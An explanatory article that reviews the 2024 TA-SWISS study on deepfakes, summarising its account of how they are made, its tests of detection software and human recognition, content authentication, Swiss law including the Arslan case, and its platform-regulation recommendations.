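# The TA-SWISS Study on Deepfakes and Manipulated Realities (2024)

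## What is the TA-SWISS study, and what did it say deepfakes could do?

Deepfakes are realistic sound recordings, images or videos made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). They usually show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. In June 2024 TA-SWISS, Switzerland's foundation for technology assessment, published a study of about 430 pages on the opportunities and risks of deepfakes for the country. The study, *Deepfakes und manipulierte Realitäten* ("Deepfakes and manipulated realities"; Karaboga, Frei and colleagues, 2024), examined the technology, public opinion, law, journalism, politics and the economy, and closed with recommendations.

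### The project and its methods

Technology assessment is research that informs parliaments, governments and the public about the possible benefits and harms of a technology. TA-SWISS, a centre of excellence of the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences, does this research. Its deepfake project ran from March 2021 to June 2024, according to *Deepfakes an manipulated realities*, an entry in the project list of EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. An advisory group accompanied the project. The full text is in German, with summaries in French, Italian and English, and TA-SWISS's *Eyes and Ears on the Test Bench* (2024) is a short English version for a broad audience.

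The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI) in Karlsruhe, Germany, coordinated the project and wrote the chapters on technology, politics and the economy. Two teams at the University of Fribourg took law and journalism. The University of Zurich's research centre on the public sphere, known as fög, was responsible for the work on public opinion. Each team brought its own methods, and the data differ a good deal in age:

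| Part of the study | Material | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Press analysis of useful applications | 241 articles | Published January 2017 to August 2022 |
| Journalism | Interviews on how newsrooms and journalism schools deal with deepfakes | Autumn and winter 2022 |
| Test of detection software | Eleven videos, two programs | May and June 2023 |
| Preliminary population survey | 660 people | June 2023 |
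| Main population survey | 1,361 people | September 2023 |

The teams also analysed Swiss law, questioned members of parliament and federal officials online, counted scientific publications and tried to make deepfakes themselves. When the study was published, the main survey was nine months old and the interviews were about a year and a half old. Such delays are quite normal for a study of public attitudes, but long for a judgement about what software can do.

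### What counts as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" dates from autumn 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which the faces of famous women replaced those of the actresses. A program named Video Rewrite had already altered John F. Kennedy's mouth movements in 1997, and film studios had long used expensive computer graphics for similar effects. Deepfakes were new because they could be made on a home computer. Another Reddit user soon released FakeApp, which, according to TA-SWISS, reduced the job to five steps that anyone could follow.

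Karaboga and colleagues define a deepfake as content that comes from AI and appears authentic but isn't. It can show a plane crash or a natural disaster as well as a person, and the maker's intention does not matter. In 2023, an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white down jacket fooled a great many people, although the researchers class it as comedy.

The study's definition of deepfakes excludes "cheapfakes", which are recordings that someone has slowed down, recut or retouched without AI. It also excludes AI-written text in a particular person's style, because usage has not settled. The study does count such text as "synthetic media", its wider term for anything that AI generates. The short English version treats "deepfake" and "synthetic media" as synonyms, which is convenient but loses the distinction.

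### How the software works

Deepfake software usually combines several neural networks, and two kinds are especially prominent. The first, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image, such as a face. The discriminator receives either a generated image or a real one from a large training set and estimates whether it is real. Each time the discriminator detects a fake, the training procedure adjusts the generator to produce fakes that are harder to detect, and the discriminator is then adjusted to the better fakes. After many rounds, the generated images are difficult to tell from real ones.

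Mathematically this is a min-max problem. In the usual notation:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is random noise and $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from the noise. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. A good discriminator makes the whole expression large, by giving real images a value near 1 and generated ones a value near 0. The generator can affect only the second term, and it lowers that term by getting its own images rated as real. (The German text has a simplified formula with "min" and "max" the other way round, because it tracks how real the result appears. The contest is the same.)

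GANs are hard to train. In "mode collapse", the generator produces only a narrow range of nearly identical images. If either network becomes much stronger than the other, learning can stop, because the correction signal shrinks towards zero as it passes back through the layers. There is also no agreed measure of how realistic the results are. Karaboga and colleagues add that GANs had trouble making hair move naturally when the head turned.

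The second kind of network is the autoencoder, which compresses an image to its essential features and then rebuilds it. It is used to change a face in existing footage, even live. The software first detects the pose and expression in every frame of the source and target videos. It then learns how the target person's features change with each expression, and then how those changes go together, such as what the eyebrows do while the mouth smiles. After this training, it can detect an expression in a frame of the source and put it on the target's face.

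From these tools come five established techniques for images and video:

- Facial reenactment changes the expression or the lip movements and leaves the person's identity alone. An actor can thus steer a politician's face, and a film company can fit an actor's lips to a dubbed translation.
- Face morphing blends two faces into one. Criminals use it to obtain a genuine passport that more than one person can travel on.
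- Face swapping replaces one face with another. By 2019 software could do this in live video without first studying the face in question.
- Face generation produces people who do not exist, for games or as virtual conversation partners.
- Full-body puppetry transfers a pose or a movement, such as a professional dancer's steps, to somebody else's body. The authors describe it as the most complicated of the five, and reviewers of one well-known example from 2018 found the joints unconvincing.

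Voices need different methods. Older text-to-speech software strings together recorded snippets, and the result sounds pieced together. Parametric systems build a model of a particular voice, including its timbre and habits of pronunciation, and can then speak any text in that voice. The model normally requires several hours of recorded speech, although a few minutes may be enough. Newer cloning software needs far less. Karaboga and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which a few seconds of audio and an ordinary laptop were enough. For almost any public figure, a talk on YouTube provides that much audio.

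### Cheap voices, expensive video

The study's central technical judgement was that convincing fake video still took considerable expertise, computing power, time and money, while convincing audio was already available at comparatively little cost. Most listeners could hardly tell a synthetic voice from a real one, and AI image generators could also produce deceptively real pictures of well-known people.

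The TA-SWISS study bases its assessment of video deepfakes partly on the researchers' own attempts to make them. It found no single product that could deliver a complete video with an animated speaker and a synthetic voice. Making one required combining several paid services, with monthly fees in the hundreds, and the quality suffered. The study therefore saw no acute danger of credible fake videos flooding social media, and expected such videos to come mainly from individuals or organised groups with the necessary skills and equipment. It also warned that even one well-placed deepfake can do great damage, whatever it costs to make.

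They said this judgement would no longer hold if the existing tools became much easier to use, or if text-to-video, which generates a video from a written description, matured and reached the general public. Text-to-video was still rudimentary in 2023. The difficulty lies in making each image in a video follow from the one before. To limit the computing power needed, Google's Imagen system first generated a tiny clip of 24 by 48 pixels at three frames per second. Further models then enlarged it to 1280 by 768 pixels and filled in the missing frames. Other researchers used latent diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step, working on a compressed representation of the picture to save computing power. They trained the model on still images first and then added the dimension of time. Neither Google's system nor Meta's Make-A-Video was open to the public, but the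 company Runway offered a limited free service. Karaboga and colleagues thought high-definition output very likely in the near future. They expected the best-known providers to build in safeguards, some users to get round them, and other developers to offer generators with no safeguards at all.

Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2, released that September, both turn a written prompt into a short clip with synchronised speech. Sora 2 also let users insert their own likeness, or that of someone who had agreed to it. Within about fifteen months of the study's publication, people making short clips largely no longer needed to combine a voice, a face and a scene from separate services, as they had in 2023. The study correctly forecast what would change the situation, but its reassurance that credible video would remain the work of specialists in the near future was soon out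 of date.

### Business uses and crime

Because much of the public debate is about harm, the researchers looked for benefits in the chapter on the economy. They searched Swiss newspapers, German-language technology magazines and a few international titles, and found 454 articles on deepfakes (the running text has 445, but the table adds up to 454). They analysed the 241 articles that discussed areas of use, opportunities or risks, and identified three fields: entertainment, education and advertising. They also listed 102 programs and apps for making deepfakes, 54 of them for faces and 30 for voices.

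Entertainment offers the most examples. For the film *Rogue One* (2016), a studio used costly computer graphics to recreate the late actor Peter Cushing. A few years later, a single YouTuber remade the scene with deepfake software. Many fans thought his version was better, and Lucasfilm hired him. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* replaced the faces of persecuted gay people to protect them while they told their stories. Other cases are more troubling. A 2021 documentary used a synthetic voice for the late television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who could no longer consent. Start-ups now sell imitations of dead relatives to the bereaved, and a South Korean television programme had parents meet a simulation of their seven-year-old daughter, who had died.

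For schools, TA-SWISS imagines history lessons in which pupils talk with deepfakes of Caesar or Catherine the Great. For advertising, it cites an existing case, Emily Pellegrini, an AI-generated influencer who appeared on Instagram in autumn 2023 and reportedly earned her anonymous creator 10,000 dollars a month. A German footballer asked her for a date several times.

This is useful as a survey of what was possible, but it cannot show how valuable any of it is. The articles run only to August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 96 of the 241 come from the *New York Times*, compared with 38 from all Swiss media combined.

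On crime, Karaboga and colleagues concluded from press reports and earlier research that fraudsters were already using deepfakes successfully, and that professional gangs would increasingly use them. A cloned voice makes a call from a "grandchild" in need of money more believable. In a company, a fake manager can talk an employee into giving up confidential information, or a synthetic voice can get past a login that relies on voice recognition. Attackers who gain access can install ransomware, which locks a firm's data until the firm pays, or copy trade secrets. Other scenarios in the study include identity theft, market manipulation, damage to a firm's reputation, and advertising fraud with invented profiles.

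It is harder to say how often this happens in Switzerland. The TA-SWISS study points to the country's wealth, its many corporate headquarters and its rank of 42nd out of 182 states in a 2020 index of national cybersecurity. It also cites a 2020 University of Bern study for the Swiss intelligence service, in which 15% of the companies questioned said they had been a target of espionage. Of the companies affected, only 13% went to the police or prosecutors, 47% did nothing, and 11% said the attack had threatened their existence. These figures make it plausible that Swiss firms are attractive victims and that many cases stay hidden, but they cover espionage of every kind, much of it by e-mail or by breaking into networks, and give no rate for deepfake fraud. The English summary is misleading here because it gives "an increase in cases" as the reason for the chapter, while the German text mentions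 only concern about growing use.

Karaboga and colleagues conclude that no single legal or technical measure can prevent or contain the harm from deepfakes, and that doing so will take a mixture of measures by the state, platforms, companies, the media, schools and citizens.

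## Can software or people recognise deepfakes?

Many of those measures work only if a program or a person can tell a deepfake from a genuine recording. In 2023 Karaboga and colleagues tested both, and neither did well. They ran eleven videos through two detection programs, which estimate how likely it is that someone used AI to make or alter a recording. They also asked 1,361 people to judge six short clips.

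### How detectors work

Some detectors look for a particular trace. The study lists seven kinds of trace, most of which result from how deepfake software works. Software that puts a generated face into an existing picture has to blend the edges, and a neural network can learn to find the seam. The face may also have the wrong shadows or differ in sharpness from its surroundings. GANs also leave a pattern in the image data that no viewer would notice but that survives compression.

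The other four kinds appear only when the video runs. Software that builds a deepfake frame by frame often causes flicker. The lips may not quite match the sound, which is easiest to see at an "m", when a real mouth closes completely. A real face changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a detector can check for this pulse. With enough footage of a well-known person, software can learn their mannerisms and pick out behaviour that doesn't fit.

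Other detectors are classifiers that developers train on genuine and fake examples so that they learn which features separate the two. They work better on compressed video than the older forensic tools, but they tend to recognise only the kinds of fake they were trained on. Anomaly detectors train only on genuine recordings and flag whatever departs from them, so they can in principle catch fakes made with new techniques.

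Karaboga and colleagues expected generators to outperform detectors in the long run. Their main reason was the feedback that a GAN's generator gets from the discriminator. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the discriminator is not the detector that a newsroom uses, and a generator learns nothing from a detector that wasn't used to train it.

The study's practical reasons for doubting detectors are better. An attacker has to find only one weakness. A detector that looks for blur fails against artificially sharpened images, and one that looks for seams fails when software generates the whole picture, as text-to-video does. Forgers can also add faint noise that misleads a classifier, even without knowing how it works. *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (Madeira and Albrecht, 2025), an overview for the German parliament, adds that forgers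 can use detectors to improve their fakes, whether or not they use GANs.

The TA-SWISS study suggested that detectors could catch up if generators ran short of human-made training data. Some researchers expected text generators to run short by 2026, but generators have kept improving.

Published results were already sobering in 2023. On three large test collections from 2019, detectors reached AUC values of 0.86, 0.76 and 0.66. AUC, the "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine recording, with ties counting half:

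$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{fake}} > s_{\text{genuine}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{fake}} = s_{\text{genuine}})$$

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Even a very low rate of false positives (genuine recordings flagged as fake) causes problems at the scale of the internet. At the 0.1% rate the study cites, ten million genuine pictures would produce 10,000 false alarms.

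### The detector test

In May 2023 the team looked for products that could check a video and found six providers: Deepware, Reality Defender, Sensity AI, DuckDuckGoose, DeepFake-o-meter and MeVer. They could use only Deepware, which was open to everyone, and MeVer, which granted access in June. DeepFake-o-meter, from the University at Buffalo, showed a permanent error message, and the other three providers had still not replied by September. A detector that takes weeks to obtain is no help to anyone who needs to expose a false video of a politician quickly.

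The researchers deliberately made the test fairly easy. They chose popular YouTube videos of five people with plenty of footage online, because the detectors were more likely to have been trained on such faces. Each person appeared in one deepfake and one genuine video. The eleventh video was the team's own recording of a conference, so they knew it was genuine, and it was probably new to the detectors.

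MeVer extracts the faces from a video, applies five detection methods and combines the results into a single probability of manipulation:

| Person shown | Score for the deepfake | Score for the genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel | Scan failed | 84% |
| Barack Obama | 1% | 13% |
| Queen Elizabeth II | 8% | 11% |
| Donald Trump | 15% | 13% |
| Volodymyr Zelensky | 84% | 44% |
| Conference speakers | (none) | 10% |

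The study doesn't specify the score above which a video counts as fake. At a threshold of 50%, MeVer caught one of the four deepfakes it could scan and passed the other three as genuine (false negatives). It passed five of the six genuine videos and wrongly flagged the one of Merkel. The researchers call the 44% score for the genuine Zelensky video unclear. MeVer therefore classified six of the ten videos correctly, as many as a program that called every video genuine would have.

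Moving the threshold doesn't help, because on these figures no cut-off classifies more than six of the ten videos correctly. The videos form 24 pairs of one fake and one genuine video. The fake has the higher score in nine pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is about 0.40. That is slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance, but with so few videos the difference is not meaningful.

Some of the errors have a visible cause. The genuine Merkel video scored 84% because MeVer gave very high scores to frames with a red tinge. In the fake Christmas speech by the Queen, some passages also scored up to 84%, but the program's combined score for the video was only 8%.

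Deepware runs up to five models and reports a separate result for each, but these results conflicted. It couldn't scan the Trump deepfake. Each of the other four deepfakes was clearly identified by exactly one model. For the Zelensky video, the other four models gave a probability of manipulation below 3%.

All the models that ran correctly identified the videos of Trump and Zelensky as genuine. Deepware's own model rated the Queen's real speech as 94% likely to be manipulated and Obama's real video as 77% likely, and no other model checked either video. Half the models wrongly flagged the team's conference recording, and a user who sees such a split cannot tell which result is correct.

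Karaboga and colleagues suspect that detectors recognise famous deepfakes by comparing them with known copies rather than analysing the content. They point out that the most accurate "method" in the results, "Analyst", was a human according to its description. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the test included no obscure deepfake that could confirm it, and MeVer missed three popular ones. Karaboga and colleagues also complain that scores were often close to 50%, but only two scores in the chapter were that close, MeVer's 44% and a 53% from Deepware, and confident mistakes were the bigger problem.

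MeVer caught one of four deepfakes, so the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 1% to 81%. The test is therefore too small to rank the two programs or show how often either of them fails, and it provides no evidence about the four products that the team couldn't use. However, both programs failed on well-known videos under favourable conditions, which supports the study's conclusion that society should not rely on current detectors, at least for those available in mid-2023.

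Two and a half years later, Madeira and Albrecht came to a similar view. Several German research projects were being funded to develop detectors, but these detectors often worked only on particular kinds of deepfake. Their overview draws partly on the TA-SWISS study, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

### The experiment with people

The main population survey in September 2023 included an experiment in which participants from German- and French-speaking Switzerland watched six silent clips, three genuine and three deepfakes. The clips showed Tom Cruise, Elon Musk, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin. Participants could watch each clip as often as they liked before rating it from 1 (certainly real) to 7 (certainly a deepfake). The researchers had graded the difficulty of the clips in their preliminary survey.

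| Difficulty | Mean rating of the deepfake | Mean rating of the genuine clip |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Medium | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Hard | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so only the easy deepfake clearly aroused suspicion. Across all six clips, the fakes average 4.4 and the genuine ones 3.6, which means people could tell them apart only slightly. The difficulty grading wasn't entirely reliable, since people rated the "easy" genuine clip as less real than the "medium" one.

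The study interprets the ratings near 4 as a sign that people were very unsure. They may have been, but the mean would also be 4.0 if half the participants were certain that a clip was real and the other half were certain that it was fake. The means show that the group as a whole failed to tell real clips from fake ones, but not how sure each person was.

About half of the participants, chosen at random, first read a short list of tips. The button to continue appeared only after 20 seconds. The tips told them to look for:

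- eyes that seem fixed, or a face that seems to float above the body;
- unrealistic teeth, strands of hair or earrings;
- a blurred or unsuitable background;
- a person who looks or behaves differently from usual.

The tips made no measurable difference (b = −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.10). In the study's models a negative coefficient means better judgement, so even the largest improvement within the interval would be less than a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had included only tips that were useful for these clips and participants applied them straight away. People who had read the tips were no more likely to take genuine clips for fakes.

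People judged the videos slightly better the more familiar they were with the person or the video (b = −0.07, interval −0.11 to −0.02). The question covered both, so some may have remembered a famous deepfake. The study first reports that better-educated people did better, by a narrow statistical margin, but two pages later it reports, from a different model, that education had no influence.

Social media literacy, which is skill in understanding and judging content on social media, was most clearly linked to how well people judged the clips. Those who scored higher on the survey's established questionnaire scale for this skill judged both kinds of clip better, especially deepfakes (b = −0.22, interval −0.34 to −0.11). General media literacy, internet skills and previous experience with deepfakes showed no such link.

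These findings are about silent pictures. Outside the experiment, people can also hear the voice, see who posted the video and check whether a reliable news outlet has reported the same thing. The experiment excluded these clues to isolate visual recognition, so it did not measure how well people would do with them.

### Advice to citizens and schools

TA-SWISS's short English version still recommends looking at details such as hair, fingers and earrings, and at unusual behaviour. The booklet reports on the next page that this advice failed in the experiment, which didn't cover fingers. The booklet also says that "common sense is probably on a par with detectors", but the study never compared the two on the same videos, and its German text says at one point that people no longer have any chance of recognising deepfakes. Practising on a website such as Detect Fakes, which the booklet also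 suggests, may be more promising, but the study didn't test it.

The full study's recommendations rely less on people spotting deepfakes by eye. Karaboga and colleagues ask citizens to use educational resources, think before sharing content, and be careful about uploading pictures and voice recordings, which forgers can use. The last recommendation is sensible for private individuals, but politicians can hardly follow it.

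The TA-SWISS study recommends that schools examine whether deepfakes belong under the media literacy goals of Lehrplan 21, the common curriculum of the German-speaking cantons, and provide lesson time and teaching materials. Public and private broadcasters could reach other groups, such as older people with little online experience.

Deepfakes and Manipulated Realities gives particular weight to general media literacy, including checking sources and asking whether content is plausible. In the study's own experiment, however, general media literacy had no connection with recognising deepfakes. The advice may still be sound, since the experiment gave people no sources to check, but support for it has to come from other evidence.

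The TA-SWISS study found a correlation between social media literacy and recognising deepfakes, and it calls such skills central. The correlation doesn't show that teaching these skills would help, because people who score well may be more attentive in general or may have seen more deepfake clips online. The short English version goes further than the data when it restates the result as "experience in the use of social media" and concludes that a high level of media literacy makes fakes easier to identify.

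A better test would teach social media literacy to a randomly chosen group over several weeks and compare it with a control group months later. Until someone does this, lessons about deepfakes are worth trying, though unproven, and there are good reasons to teach children to check sources anyway. The study also suggests that short tips might encourage critical thinking indirectly, but acknowledges that it didn't test this.

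### Proving that a recording is genuine

Another approach is to mark genuine recordings instead of looking for traces of forgery. Content authentication attaches a signature or label to a recording so that people can check its origin. A common tool is the hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file and that changes if even a single pixel changes. A publisher can store the hash of the original, for example in a blockchain, and anyone can compare it with the hash of their own copy. Because a dishonest source could fake a picture before registering it, developers are also working on cameras that sign a recording as they make it.

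The main industry effort is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It unites an Adobe-led group of media, technology and camera companies with Project Origin, which Microsoft started with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times*. When the study appeared, the coalition hoped to have its technology in many cameras within two to five years.

Authentication has several weaknesses. A signature can show that a file is unchanged, but not that it gives a true picture of events. Actors can stage an event in front of a signing camera, and a genuine video of a bombing usually begins after the explosion and may mislead people about what came before. Hackers have already bypassed signing processes, and a deepfake with a valid signature would be more convincing than one without. Viewers would also need a tool such as a browser plug-in to check signatures, which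 few would probably use, according to the study. If a simple hash is used, a platform that compresses a video changes its hash even though nobody has manipulated the content.

The most serious objection to signatures is that they could put people in danger. A signature that shows who recorded something, and where, helps viewers judge it, but it could also help an authoritarian government or a secret service find a whistleblower or a human rights activist. Removing these details would protect such people but make the signature less useful. If audiences came to distrust everything unsigned, they would also distrust recordings from people with good reason to stay anonymous.

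Karaboga and colleagues therefore recommend, with reservations, that politicians and interested organisations follow the development of both authentication and the labelling of deepfakes by software makers, and perhaps fund trials. They hope that most genuine content would carry a signature and most deepfakes a label. Making an unlabelled deepfake would then require special software or programming skill, so fewer people could do it. But they also forecast that some developers would offer generators without safeguards. If such generators are easy to find, unlabelled deepfakes will remain common, and some viewers will take the missing label as a sign that a video is real. Madeira and Albrecht also warn that malicious actors can manipulate or circumvent both watermarks and cryptographic signatures.

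### Advice to organisations

Because a cloned voice can defeat voice recognition, the study recommends that organisations use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. This is its most convincing advice for organisations because it should work even when nobody notices the fake. If an employee is taken in by a call from a fake manager, the attacker still lacks the second factor. The study didn't test this, however.

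The TA-SWISS study also advises organisations to prepare a team, or train their existing press staff, to answer a damaging deepfake quickly with a video of their own. It recommends that staff in every industry learn how such attacks work, how to protect themselves and what rights they have, and that computer science courses give more room to ethics and human rights, because their graduates may write deepfake software.

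Finally, the study recommends that organisations voluntarily report deepfake attacks to the police, the Federal Office for Cybersecurity or private consultants. Reporting would help victims limit the damage and would warn others about new methods. However, it is doubtful that many firms would do so, since few of the Swiss companies affected by espionage had gone to the authorities.

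## Does Swiss law protect people from deepfakes, and what should the state and platforms do?

Switzerland had no law specifically about deepfakes when the TA-SWISS study appeared, so the legal chapter examines the general law and concludes that it already covers most harmful uses. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, had taken the same view in August 2023 in its reply to a parliamentary motion to regulate deepfakes. Enforcement is weaker, and Karaboga and colleagues mainly ask for rules that make large platforms act on complaints, rather than for new offences.

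### What protects the maker

Anyone may make a deepfake as long as it violates nobody's rights. The Federal Constitution protects freedom of opinion and information (Article 16) and of art (Article 21), and this protection extends, up to a point, to false statements. Some legal scholars would exclude deliberate deception, as Germany's Constitutional Court does. This would probably make little difference in practice, because a court weighing the interests involved would count the intention to deceive against the maker. The state can restrict harmful deepfakes if the restriction serves a public interest and is proportionate (Article 36). It is not allowed to screen everything on the internet before publication.

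Copyright can protect a deepfake if a person made creative choices, for instance in selecting or adjusting the images, but not if they only started a program that did the rest. Using other people's pictures or recordings as raw material normally requires their consent (Article 11 of the Copyright Act), with exceptions for parody and for use within a small private circle. Copyright is of little use to most victims because it usually belongs to the photographer, not the person in the photograph.

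### Personality rights and data protection

The victim's main protection is in the Civil Code. Personality rights (Articles 27 and following) cover a person's honour, privacy, image and voice, and Article 29 protects the name. A court first asks whether someone has violated these rights and then whether the violation was justified. Karaboga and colleagues state that making a deepfake of a specific person is always a violation. The maker can justify it only with the person's consent, a legal provision or an overriding private or public interest. The victim does not have to prove fault.

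Satire is the most likely justification for a deepfake. The Federal Supreme Court looks for an aggressive, a social and an aesthetic element in satire, and the attack should target a kind of behaviour or an institution rather than one individual. The study infers that an obviously satirical deepfake is easier to defend than a realistic one. Relatives can also object to some extent to a deepfake of a dead person, but only by invoking their own personality rights.

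The Data Protection Act adds little for a victim who already has a claim under the Civil Code. But it does require the maker of a face swap to get consent from both the person whose face the software inserts and the person whose body was in the original footage, because the swap uses data from both.

### The criminal offences

Several offences in the Criminal Code can apply, depending on what somebody does with the deepfake:

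| Offence | Article | When a deepfake may qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 146 | It deceives a victim cunningly for money. A crude fake that minimal attention would expose may not count. |
| Computer fraud | 147 | A copied face or voice gets past a biometric login. |
| Extortion, threats, coercion | 156, 180, 181 | Somebody uses it to frighten a person or force them to do something. |
| Defamation and insult | 173, 174, 177 | It damages a person's honour. Sharing it can also be an offence. |
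| Identity misuse | 179decies | Somebody takes on another person's identity to harm them or gain an advantage. A mere prank is exempt. |
| Pornography | 197 | Somebody shows it publicly or sends it unasked. |
| Forwarding non-public sexual content | 197a | Somebody passes it on without the consent of the recognisable person. |
| Sexual harassment | 198 | Somebody sends it to a person as a gross sexual affront. |
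| Frightening the population | 258 | It simulates a danger to life or property. |

Outside the Criminal Code, Article 155 of the Financial Market Infrastructure Act covers false information that someone knowingly spreads to manipulate share prices.

The list of applicable laws is long, but they protect least against pornographic deepfakes, which do most of the damage. The study cites estimates that up to 95% of deepfakes are pornographic images of women. According to the Federal Supreme Court, an intimate picture does not in itself violate a person's honour. A deepfake that suggests the victim works in pornography probably does, but a merely revealing one may not. Even where defamation law applies, it addresses harm to the victim's reputation and ignores their sexual self-determination. The pornography offence does not help if the perpetrator shows the deepfake only in a closed forum.

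Article 197a, which came into force in July 2024, may close part of this gap. Karaboga and colleagues think it applies to deepfakes, at least those good enough to deceive, but this is not a court ruling and could be challenged. Parliament wrote the article mainly against revenge pornography, in which someone passes on a real private recording. A defence lawyer could argue that an invented scene was never "non-public content", or that a person who makes and posts a deepfake isn't forwarding anything. Criminal courts must be careful about stretching an offence beyond its wording, so a clear provision on sexual deepfakes would be safer.

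The study only asks for a deeper debate on whether such acts belong among the sexual offences, and leaves open whether making a pornographic deepfake of an adult purely for private use should be a crime. The law is much stricter on pornographic images of children. Making or possessing them is an offence even if software generated the whole picture (Article 197, paragraphs 4 and 5), although it is unsettled whether the lower penalty for "not actual" acts applies.

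### Broadcasters have duties that platforms lack

Article 93 of the Constitution and Article 4 of the Radio and Television Act require radio and television to present events fairly. A Swiss broadcaster that shows a deepfake must therefore say so, and viewers can complain to an independent authority. Social media platforms had no comparable duty, even though the same video can reach far more people there. Strict broadcasting rules were justified on the grounds that moving pictures and sound influence people more directly than print does, and that argument applies equally to a video on TikTok.

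The Radio and Television Act covers only Swiss broadcasters. A European convention allows Switzerland to restrict a foreign channel after serious and persistent breaches, but it has no explicit rule on disinformation.

Swiss law gives elections some specific protection. Private individuals may campaign more or less as they like, but misleading claims immediately before a vote are inadmissible, and the authorities have to correct them. If the deception was far-reaching and the authorities failed to correct it or had no time to, the result should not stand. This is a drastic remedy, and it would be hard to show that one video had affected enough voters.

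### One victim's path through the system

Suppose a woman in Switzerland finds a pornographic deepfake of herself on a foreign social network, posted from an anonymous account. She can first report it to the platform or write to the company that hosts the site. Under an industry code, Swiss hosting companies should pass such complaints on, and they can temporarily block a site in clear cases. She can also ask search engines to remove the result. If everyone cooperates, these steps may resolve the matter.

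If they do not, she can file a civil suit or a criminal complaint. Swiss civil procedure does not allow a suit against an unknown person, so if she cannot identify the perpetrator, she can sue only the platform. The Civil Code has no explicit rule on a platform's liability, and the case law is divided. In 2013 the Federal Supreme Court held a newspaper company responsible for a blog it hosted, even without knowledge of the content. In 2015 it ruled that a passive party is liable only if it had a duty to act. Most lawyers accept that a victim can demand that a host delete content, but it is disputed whether she can demand that the platform prevent future uploads. Compensation requires fault, which usually arises only once the platform has ignored a report.

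She also has to advance the court costs. A court can order immediate removal without hearing the other side. The Lugano Convention makes civil judgments easier to enforce across much of Europe, but it does not cover these emergency orders. In a country without a suitable agreement, a court may examine the case afresh under its own law. Even if she wins, damage to her reputation counts as financial loss only if she can express it in francs, though she can claim compensation for emotional suffering.

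A criminal complaint costs her less, and its big advantage is that the authorities can investigate an unknown perpetrator. They can demand the last six months of connection data from Swiss telecom companies. But the platform that holds the data needed to identify the account is foreign and not bound by Swiss surveillance law. The Federal Supreme Court has ruled that a demand for such data must go to the company that controls them, not to its local subsidiary. So the authorities depend on voluntary help or on slow requests to another state.

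Meanwhile other users may have copied the video, and each copy needs a new request. A lawsuit can draw further attention to it.

The legal chapter identifies these obstacles convincingly, but it doesn't show how many Swiss victims tried to have a deepfake removed, how long removal took or how often platforms refused. Much of its account of enforcement also relies on federal reports from 2011 and 2015, before deepfakes existed.

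### The Arslan case

In Switzerland's best-known case, the victim knew who was responsible. On 16 October 2023, six days before the federal elections, Andreas Glarner published a fake video of Sibel Arslan on X and Instagram. Both were members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, Glarner for the right-wing Swiss People's Party and Arslan for the Greens. The video was titled "If Sibel Arslan were honest", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliamentarian has to pay damages for fake video*. In it, Arslan, who was born in Turkey, appeared to call for the deportation of all criminal Turks and to urge people to vote for Glarner.

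About two weeks earlier, five parties, including the Greens, had promised to declare any use of AI in their campaigns and not to use AI-generated images or sound to attack opponents. The Swiss People's Party and the Liberals did not join, saying it was hard to separate permissible advertising and satire from negative campaigning.

Arslan sued for violation of her personality rights and won. According to Karaboga and colleagues, the court ruled at the end of 2023. Glarner had to pay almost 4,000 francs, which Swissinfo describes as damages. The study calls the payment a *Geldstrafe*, a criminal fine, but that term does not fit a civil case.

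The criminal case moved much more slowly. The offence of identity misuse had been in force for only six weeks when Glarner posted the video, and as a member of parliament he had immunity. blue News' *Glarner may be investigated for fake video* reported that he lost it after a hearing before the National Council's immunity committee and was under criminal investigation. The legal affairs committee of the upper house confirmed the decision, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss politician loses immunity after publishing deepfake video*. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Swiss MP Faces Legal Action Over AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2025), is dated 27 June 2025, more than twenty months after the video. Lifting immunity allows prosecutors to investigate but does not establish that Glarner committed an offence.

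Arslan's civil victory suggests that personality rights work reasonably well in Switzerland against a known perpetrator, but it is little evidence of how well they work against anonymous foreign accounts. The ruling also came too late for the election, and a payment of 4,000 francs is unlikely to deter a well-funded campaign.

### What the study recommends

Karaboga and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with deepfakes. Several American states have passed specific laws. California, for example, prohibited harmful manipulated depictions of candidates in the 60 days before an election, and critics objected that the law restricted free speech. (Karaboga and colleagues wrongly write that California made no exception for satire, but the law exempted satire and parody. They also wrongly write that the US Congress passed the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, which would have made watermarks compulsory.)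 The European Union regulates platforms and AI more generally. Switzerland had relied on existing law, mostly because it was waiting, not by deliberate choice.

The authors prefer the European route. Their model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to take reports of illegal content, protect the rights of the users concerned and publish information about risks. The largest platforms face fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. For Switzerland, the study recommends that a law on platforms should:

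- oblige them to cooperate more closely with prosecutors;
- require a system for reporting content;
- require them to delete or block a reported deepfake if there is reasonable suspicion that it violates someone's rights;
- settle whether a person must take part in decisions about deletion;
- make those decisions more transparent and give the people affected a way to appeal;
- require regular reports on compliance.

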